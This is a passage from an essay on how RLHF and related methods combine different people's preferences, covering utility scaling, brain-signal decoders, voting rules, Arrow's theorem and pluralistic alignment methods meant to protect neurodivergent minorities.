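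Even with better data on people's choices, we can't compare the strength of Tom's preferences with Mira's. Suppose Tom is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and some third answer. Then B lies halfway between the other two for him. With enough choices like this, an economist can work out the relative size of all the gaps between Tom's options. But if the numbers u describe his choices, so do a × u + b, for any positive a and any b. Tom's choices don't determine a, which we would need to know to add his preferences to Mira's. RLHF has the same difficulty if engineers estimate a separate score for each rater and add the scores.

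John Harsanyi was more optimistic. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he pointed out that we compare people's welfare all the time, for example when we give a spare ticket to the friend who would enjoy it more. We do this by imagining ourselves in each friend's place, with that friend's tastes and not our own. He argued that if two people are alike in every way we can observe, we have no reason to suppose that they differ in some hidden capacity for satisfaction. When people differ in ways we can observe, we can try to learn how those differences usually affect what they feel.

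This is a good answer to the Brahmin, who offered no evidence for the factor of ten, and it describes what most of us do in practice. But it works best between people who are alike, and the double empathy problem suggests that people may be bad at imagining the experience of someone with a different neurotype. A neurotypical designer who finds a flickering light mildly annoying may be unable to imagine how unbearable it is for an autistic colleague. If the designer assumes the colleague is similar, the colleague's distress will count for too little.

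### Giving everyone the same scale

Another response is to give everyone an equal scale instead of trying to measure the true one. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proposed setting each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1 before adding the scores together. This scaling produced the tie between Mira and Tom. It prevents people from dominating the result because they have large blood vessels or tend to exaggerate.

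But with only two options, it also makes the size of the signals irrelevant. Everyone who prefers A contributes 1 to A and 0 to B, so the result is the same as a majority vote. Engineers could get that result without scanning anybody, by asking people which answer they prefer.

With more options, the result can depend on answers that nobody wants. Suppose the AI also considers a third answer, which makes fun of the sick friend. Mira's signal for it is 1, the same as for blaming the woman, while Tom detests it and his signal is −2. His strong dislike widens his range, which now runs from −2 to 2.5, so his preference for B over A fills only a third of it. The totals become 1.67 for A and 1 for B, and the AI excuses the woman.

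Dividing each person's values by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are, equalises the variance and reduces the influence of a single extreme option. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* that this is a better way to give people an equal say. Equalising the variance can give a different result from equalising the range. Suppose Mira's values for three answers are 1, 0 and 0, and Tom's are 0, 1 and 0.5. Both sets of values have a range of 1, so the first two answers tie when the values are added. After dividing by the standard deviations, which are 0.47 for Mira and 0.41 for Tom, Tom's favourite beats Mira's by 2.45 to 2.12.

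Neuroscientists often do something similar for purely technical reasons. Barbarant and colleagues, for example, used z-scored brain maps in one of their decoding tests. Z-scoring usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts measurements on a common scale and often makes decoders work better. An engineer who z-scored reward signals as a routine step could equalise people's influence, or come close to it, without having decided to.

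The main objection to all of these methods is that people's stakes sometimes differ. Suppose an AI orders one lunch for Mira and Tom to share. Mira slightly prefers peanut noodles to rice, and Tom has a severe peanut allergy. If each person's preferences are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two dishes tie, even though rice is clearly the better choice. Similarly, if depression reduces how much someone enjoys rewards, equalising the signals hides that loss, but leaving them as they are gives less influence to a person who is already getting less out of life. Equal scales are easier to defend as a rule for sharing influence than as a measurement of how much people care.

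### Could neuroscience find the missing unit?

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that would continuously record how much pleasure a person was feeling. A modern version would have to measure both g and k.

Comparing nerve activity between people is difficult but possible. Engineers could ask people to hold their breath, which increases blood flow throughout the brain, and measure how much each person's signal rises. If Tom's rises twice as much as Mira's, they would have good reason to halve his other signals. This adjustment would be worth making just to improve comparisons of nerve activity.

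Measuring k, the amount of activity Tom's brain produces for each unit of worth, is harder because it requires first knowing how much an outcome is worth to him. Scans don't measure value independently of activity, so they can't confirm that k is the same for everybody. Assuming that it is the same applies Harsanyi's principle to neurons, and this has some appeal when two brains are similar.

There is also evidence that k varies even within one brain. Some neurons that represent the value of an offer adapt to the range of offers available. Suppose such a neuron's activity can go from 0 to 10. When prizes range from nothing to £2, a £1 prize produces an activity of 5. When they range from nothing to £10, the same prize produces an activity of 1. This adaptation uses the neuron's limited range efficiently, but the neuron's activity then shows how good an offer is compared with the alternatives,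 not its absolute value. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* points out that a brain which compared the activity of such neurons directly would make arbitrary choices, because changing the range of one good would change how much of it seemed worth the same as a fixed amount of another. The paper argues that the brain's decision circuit corrects for this.

fMRI shows the same kind of adaptation. According to *Adaptive coding of reward in schizophrenia, its change over time*, earlier studies found that the brain's response rises more steeply with reward when the range of possible rewards is narrow. Engineers would at least need to show everyone the same set of answers. Even that may not be enough. If Tom cares intensely about all of the answers and Mira hardly cares about any, neurons that adapt fully to each person's own range would produce equally large signals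 in both. The brain would already have done its own version of 0–1 scaling and removed the difference that the engineers wanted to measure.

I doubt that a scan will ever give us a precise exchange rate between two people's concerns, but rough comparisons are often enough. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen used the example of Nero playing the fiddle while Rome burned. We don't need to know exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with each Roman's suffering to conclude that the fire made things worse overall. Similarly, B beats A in the original example as long as Tom's true scale is more than two thirds of the recorded one. If calibration, interviews and his willingness to make sacrifices all put that ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the engineers can conclude that B is better. If the estimates run from 0.4 to 1.5, they should admit that the signals don't show which option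 is better.

Sacrifices are also hard to compare between people, because £1 matters more to someone who has very little money. Time is a somewhat better measure, though giving up an hour is also harder for some people than others. Several imperfect measures that agree would be more convincing than any one alone, and a brain signal could reasonably be one of them.

### What decoders lack now

The wrongness decoder shows how far current methods are from a common unit. Its pooled correlations were much lower than its within-person correlations, and only the pooled ones depend on each person's baseline and scale. We would expect this gap if the decoder can rank one person's judgments but has no zero point or unit that holds across people.

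Decoders for other experiences have the same gap. Hopp and colleagues also report results for two existing decoders, each tested on the kind of experience it was built to detect.

| Decoder | Within-person correlation | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant feelings about pictures | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Disgust | 0.89 | 0.62 |

Pain researchers have run into a similar difficulty. Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, found that each person's brain activity followed small changes in painful heat, but they couldn't find activity that explained why some people reported more pain than others. Pain should be an easier case than moral judgment, since researchers can apply the same heat to everyone.

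We can't infer from the gap how much people's values differ in scale, because it has several other possible causes. The wrongness decoder's within-person figures are inflated because they rest on so few averages. People may use the rating scale differently, so one person's 3 is another's 4. Some people's scans are noisier. Poor matching could also contribute, since predictions will be weaker for people whose fine patterns differ from the group's, like the 20 who used pattern q.

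Researchers could separate some of these causes by using a few of each person's ratings to set that person's baseline and scale, then testing the decoder on their other ratings. If the pooled correlation rose close to the within-person correlation, differences in baseline and scale would explain most of the gap. Researchers could also repeat the test after hyperalignment to see how much it helps to match people's brain response patterns more closely.

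But this kind of calibration takes its unit from the ratings. Even a pooled correlation of 1 would show only that the decoder could predict which number each person would choose. If Mira and Tom both rated a broken promise 3 and the decoder predicted both ratings perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether they disapproved of it equally.

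## Which ways of combining people protect minorities?

Even if engineers solved the problem of scale, so that a 9 from Mira meant the same as a 9 from Tom, they would still have to choose an aggregation rule. Different rules can produce different answers from the same numbers.

Imagine that 100 people rate three answers about the woman with the coffee. Answer A excuses her, answer B blames her, and answer C says that she meant no harm but should apologise to her friend. Seventy people, including Mira, give A 10, C 9 and B 0. The other thirty, including Tom, give B 10, C 8 and A 0.

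| Rule | A: excuse | B: blame | C: apologise | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 70 | 30 | 0 | A |
| Borda count | 140 | 60 | 100 | A |
| Mean value | 7 | 3 | 8.7 | C |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 8 | C |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 0 | 8.7 | C |

In a Borda count, each person gives two points to their favourite answer, one to the next and none to the last. Maximin judges an answer by its value to whoever likes it least. Nash welfare multiplies everyone's values together, so a single zero sinks an answer. (The table gives the hundredth root of the product, which puts it back on the original scale.)

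The thirty get nothing from A, and choosing C instead would give each of the seventy only one point less. Neither counting first choices nor the Borda count can take this into account, because both use only the order of people's preferences.

The mean protects the thirty here because the seventy value C only slightly less than A. If the seventy valued C at 6 instead of 9, its mean would be 6.6 and A would win. Even with the original values, A has the higher mean whenever Tom's side makes up less than a ninth of the group. Many neurotypes are much rarer than that, at around 2% of people. If Tom's side were that small, the mean would choose A, which they value at zero, while maximin and Nash welfare would still choose C.

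### Ordinary training as a vote

RLHF behaves much like the Borda row of the table. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a single reward model fitted to many people's comparisons ranks answers by their Borda counts, which it defines as the average share of comparisons an answer wins. If people always choose the answer they value more, A wins 70% of its comparisons, C wins 50% and B wins 30%. These shares are the table's Borda totals divided by 200.

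Engineers fit a reward model by adjusting the scores until the model predicts as many wins for each answer as that answer actually got. An answer with more wins therefore gets a higher score. In the example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.58 for A, 0 for C and −0.58 for B. An AI trained to maximise the score would give answer A, and no one could tell from the scores that thirty people place no value on A.

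The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a different result, that RLHF follows pairwise majorities when only one person judges each pair. That wouldn't help Tom, because A beats both other answers by 70 to 30.

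Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which suits most users slightly better but leaves poorer students without information they badly need.

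The result can change if people choose inconsistently. Suppose each person chooses between two answers with the probability formula that RLHF uses, so that near-ties are close to a coin toss. If we rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and multiply the gaps between them by 5, the seventy choose A over C only 62% of the time, because they like both, while the thirty choose C over A 98% of the time. C now wins 67% of its comparisons and A wins 57%, so ordinary training would pick C.

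Hesitation therefore carries information about how much people care, and recording only firm choices loses that information. This supports Donoso's case for recording hesitation, although engineers could also ask people how strongly they prefer one answer.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average satisfaction a training method can lose when people's choices waver like this. They define distortion as the best possible average value divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. For the single case of the 100 people with firm choices, the ratio is 8.7/7, or about 1.24. Let β be the number that multiplies the gaps (5 in the example above). No method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. Ordinary RLHF's distortion can be at least twice that when β is large, and much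 higher once engineers limit how far the model may drift from its starting point.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. This is an advance for the average user, but a good average can still leave out a small minority. If people's choices are firm, Nash learning would also give answer A every time.

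Engineers can choose another voting rule by changing the loss function, the formula that penalises a reward model's errors during training. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that different loss functions correspond to different voting rules.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a method that aims to give each answer a probability proportional to the number of people who rank it first. The method estimates the possible group sizes from the comparisons, so nobody has to reveal which group they belong to. It also limits how much a group can gain by lying about its preferences. But it doesn't guarantee any probability to an answer that is everyone's second choice. In the example, exact proportionality would give A 70% of the time and B 30%. The seventy would get 7 on average and the thirty would get 3, whereas always choosing C would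 give them 9 and 8.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Another odd property of the Borda count is that adding reworded copies of an answer can change the winner. Suppose the AI generates two more answers that differ from C only in wording, and everyone ranks them just below C. With five answers, a first place earns four points and a last place earns none. A gets 280 points and C gets 300, so C wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A or C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such "clone effects" among the ways RLHF could go wrong. The clones help the minority in this example, but clones of A would help the majority.

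A well-known theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that it is hard to avoid problems of this kind. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains, it concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
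- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The Borda count violates the second condition, as the example with clones showed. Voting on each pair separately satisfies it, but may not produce a ranking. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers train AI through RLHF while treating every rater equally. That conclusion is too strong if developers can use more than rankings. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concedes that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly to RLHF. It uses the theorem only to support a broader point, which seems right, that no way of combining conflicting preferences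 is neutral.

The theorem also doesn't explain why Tom's side loses. The 100 people's votes contain no cycle, so pairwise majorities rank the answers A, C, B. The problem is that A is worth nothing to thirty people, and Arrow's conditions don't address that.

Arrow's theorem also does not apply to rules that compare how much different people gain or lose, such as the mean and maximin. Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, but Amartya Sen argued that using them can be justified. Current brain decoders lack a common unit for comparing the strength of different people's preferences, so brain data do not yet offer a way around the theorem. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that the theorem covers only deterministic rules, so it does not apply to randomised methods such as Nash learning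 either.

### Keeping the disagreement

A reward model could also record how much people disagree. In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested this on a mix of unlabelled comparisons, some rewarding the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two together, so the method had detected the hidden conflict.

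Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range also made the reward model safer. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The best version that used the bottom of the range did so 13% of the time and was nearly as good as the ordinary model at identifying helpful answers.

This is attractive for protecting neurotypes because nobody has to disclose a diagnosis. If the method recovered people's true values in the example, A's values would range from 0 to 10 and C's from 8 to 9, so a cautious engineer would choose C. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that comparisons alone can't always reveal even the average value of an answer. The engineer also has to decide how cautious to be. Scoring answers by the value that only 5% of raters fall below could miss a group that makes up 2% of raters.

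In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, such as toxicity and helpfulness. When several people rated the same answer, they disagreed about 85% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's rating did, and using a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than using a yes-or-no question.

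So keeping disagreement doesn't have to make a model worse. But another language model scored the toxicity, and lower toxicity doesn't show that minorities were happier with the answers. The researchers recorded people's gender, age, ethnicity and politics, but not their neurotype. Agreement within each group was also low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Someone's group would therefore be a poor predictor of how they rated a particular answer, and neurotype may well be too.

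Engineers can go further and model each rater. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of shared reward functions, V₁ to V_K, and gives each person n their own weights:

reward for person n = w_n1·V₁ + w_n2·V₂ + … + w_nK·V_K

One function might reward attention to what the woman believed, and another concern for her friend. Mira's weights could then be 0.8 and 0.2, and Tom's 0.3 and 0.7. Engineers need only a few comparisons to estimate a new person's weights, because the functions already exist. The individual models are then potential members of a jury.

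The functions may come mostly from the majority. If an autistic rater cares about something that few others mention, such as whether an answer can be taken literally, there may be no function for it, and then no choice of weights would represent that person well.

### Helping the worst-off group

Keeping people's views separate still leaves the question of what to do when they conflict. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to groups. Its method sorts raters into clusters by their choices and trains a reward model for each cluster. At every training step, it finds the cluster the AI currently serves worst and improves the AI for that cluster.

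When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% and 42%, which is worse than chance for the minority. In the final test, a judge compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model. The maximin model won 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. The model trained on the ten-to-one data won 55% and 45%.

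Protecting the minority did not leave the majority worse off in that test. But the researchers used GPT-4 to simulate all the raters, with instructions to prefer certain kinds of answer, and set the number of clusters to two. Real people don't divide so neatly. Still, clustering by judgments has an advantage over clustering by diagnosis, since an autistic person who agrees with Mira would join Mira's cluster.

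Maximin can also let one extreme or badly measured person decide the result. Suppose a 101st person joins, whose brain signal gives C a value of 1. Engineers also add answer D, a refusal to discuss the matter, which all 101 people value at 2. The lowest value is now 1 for C and 2 for D, so maximin selects D instead of C. The first 100 people each lose six or seven points, while the new person gains one point, or nothing if the low signal was only noise.

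Using groups makes this less likely, because errors partly cancel out within a group. But they cancel least in small groups, which maximin is supposed to protect. Nash welfare would keep C in this example, but it would also reject C if the new person's signal were exactly 0. An fMRI signal has no natural zero, so the result could depend on how engineers processed the scan.

### Giving people different answers

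In the original example, an AI could give A to the seventy and B to the thirty, so everyone would get 10, which is better than any shared answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a way to do this when groups overlap. Engineers name the groups in advance. The method keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and gives each user a blend of the mixes for their groups. With enough data, no single mix of answers would beat the AI by much in a vote within any of the named groups.

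The researchers tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The six groups were everyone together and five groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The researchers used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person for training. They then divided the value of each group's best single mix by the value the group got, so a lower ratio is better. For the worst-off group, this ratio averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Picking a coffee at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning on everybody's preferences was worse for that group than no training.

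Allowing groups to overlap matters for neurotypes, since the same person may be autistic and also have ADHD and alexithymia. But the AI needs information about which groups a user belongs to, both during and after training. Many people have no diagnosis, dispute the one they have or prefer to keep it private. Engineers also need roughly fifty times as many comparisons to learn about a group that makes up 2% of users as accurately as about the whole population.

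Some personalization methods learn directly from the user instead of relying on labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Mahbub et al., 2026) describes several, including PReF, which selects informative questions to ask a person and then adapts the model's answers during use. Users can also tell the AI what they want. In Gupta and Buryi's tests on masking, this worked better than stating a neurotype. A request such as "tell me directly if I'm wrong" reveals less than a diagnosis and is more useful to the AI.

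Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found a need for such flexibility in 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for. Of the 49% who did, some wanted sources, others expert opinion and others unpopular views. People also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction they couldn't express by choosing between two answers.

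Personalisation stops working when one decision affects everyone. If Mira and Tom are only asking for an opinion, Mira's AI can excuse the woman with the coffee and Tom's can blame her. But if the woman's employer uses an AI to decide whether to dismiss her, she can't be both dismissed and kept on. People who never adjust a shared model also all get the same defaults. Even a private answer can affect others, for example if Tom asks for help writing the woman a cruel message. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", where users can adjust a model only within limits set by the community, but someone still has to combine people's views to set those limits.

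### Asking people for their reasons

People might agree more easily if they discussed what matters to them instead of choosing between finished answers. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* proposes a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a chatbot interviews each person about a particular situation and turns what they say into a card describing what they would pay attention to when choosing. Participants then say which of two cards is wiser in that situation, and their judgments form a network called a moral graph.

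The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive prompts, including one about abortion. About 89% felt well represented, and about the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, even though nobody had named those people as experts in advance.

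This is encouraging for minorities with knowledge that others lack. An autistic participant could explain why a hint is unkind to someone who won't notice it, and others might recognise the point as wise. But if 2% of the sample were autistic, all ten of those people could have been among the roughly 55 participants who did not say they felt well represented. The interviews also favour people who are comfortable expressing themselves in text. The researchers didn't train a model on the graph, and they say the method is less suitable for conflicts in which one side must lose.

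In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) used dialogue to model individuals rather than find a consensus. In one study, 21 people watched a simulated agent pick apples near its neighbours' orchards, then said whether it was behaving respectfully and why. A chatbot guessed what each person's judgments depended on, suggested other things to consider and let them change their minds. The resulting reward models captured people's different ideas of respect more accurately than simpler systems did. A second study, with nine people, did the same for decisions by self-driving cars. Both studies were small, but they show that engineers can learn about someone's moral outlook by asking for reasons, without knowing their neurotype.

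### A combined design

These methods have different weaknesses, so a sensible design would use several of them. The following combination draws on ideas from different sources, and nobody has built or tested it.

1. A broad panel judges the AI's answers, says how strongly it holds each view and gives reasons. People who can't or don't want to enter a scanner take part on equal terms.
2. Engineers model each person separately and keep the disagreements.
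3. Some volunteers also have their brain activity recorded. If a recording suggests hesitation, or a reaction that doesn't fit the rating, an interviewer asks that person to think again. The person's considered judgment counts, and the recording has no vote.
4. When an answer affects only the user, the AI follows that user's stated preferences, within limits.
5. When an answer affects other people, engineers group panel members who judge alike, whatever their diagnoses. They reject any answer that one of these groups values below some minimum, then choose the remaining answer with the highest mean. If every answer fails, the panel discusses the case and looks for new ones.

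With a minimum of 5, only C passes in the original example, even if Tom's side shrinks to 2% of the panel. Engineers would set a minimum group size so that one noisy rating couldn't block an answer, as it did under maximin. The seventy could block C by falsely rating it 0, but that wouldn't get them A, because the thirty would still reject it.

The third step relies on a distinction in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) between raters who extend the designers' own preferences to new cases, raters who provide evidence, and raters who exercise authority over what the AI should do. In this design, people's judgments have authority, and brain recordings are only evidence about whether a judgment needs a second look. The recordings could be useful where a rating hides doubt, so inconsistent trials like those Zhang and colleagues discarded would be among the most valuable.

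Engineers should also test the finished AI against individual panel members' judgments. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this perspectivist evaluation and warns that scoring a model only against the majority's label can hide structured disagreement.

The design's most obvious weakness is that someone has to choose the minimum. A minimum of 5 protects Tom's side, but a minimum of 8.5 would also reject C and leave no answer. Someone also has to decide how small a group can be and still get this protection, and people with rarer views would have to rely on fixed rights. People often disagree about which matters affect only the user. Using a minimum also assumes that a 5 means roughly the same to everyone.

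The brain recordings could introduce a new unfairness. Suppose a decoder trained mostly on neurotypical people wrongly flags 10% of their answers and 30% of autistic people's. Autistic panel members would have to defend their judgments three times as often, and some might change their answers under the pressure. Interviewers could reduce the pressure by also asking again about answers chosen at random, without telling anyone which ones the decoder had flagged.

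Those random checks would also show whether the recordings are useful. If people revised 20% of the flagged answers and 19% of the random ones, the decoder would add almost nothing. Engineers should compare it with cheaper signs of doubt, such as a slow response or a rater saying "I'm not sure". If those worked as well, the panel would not need the scanner.
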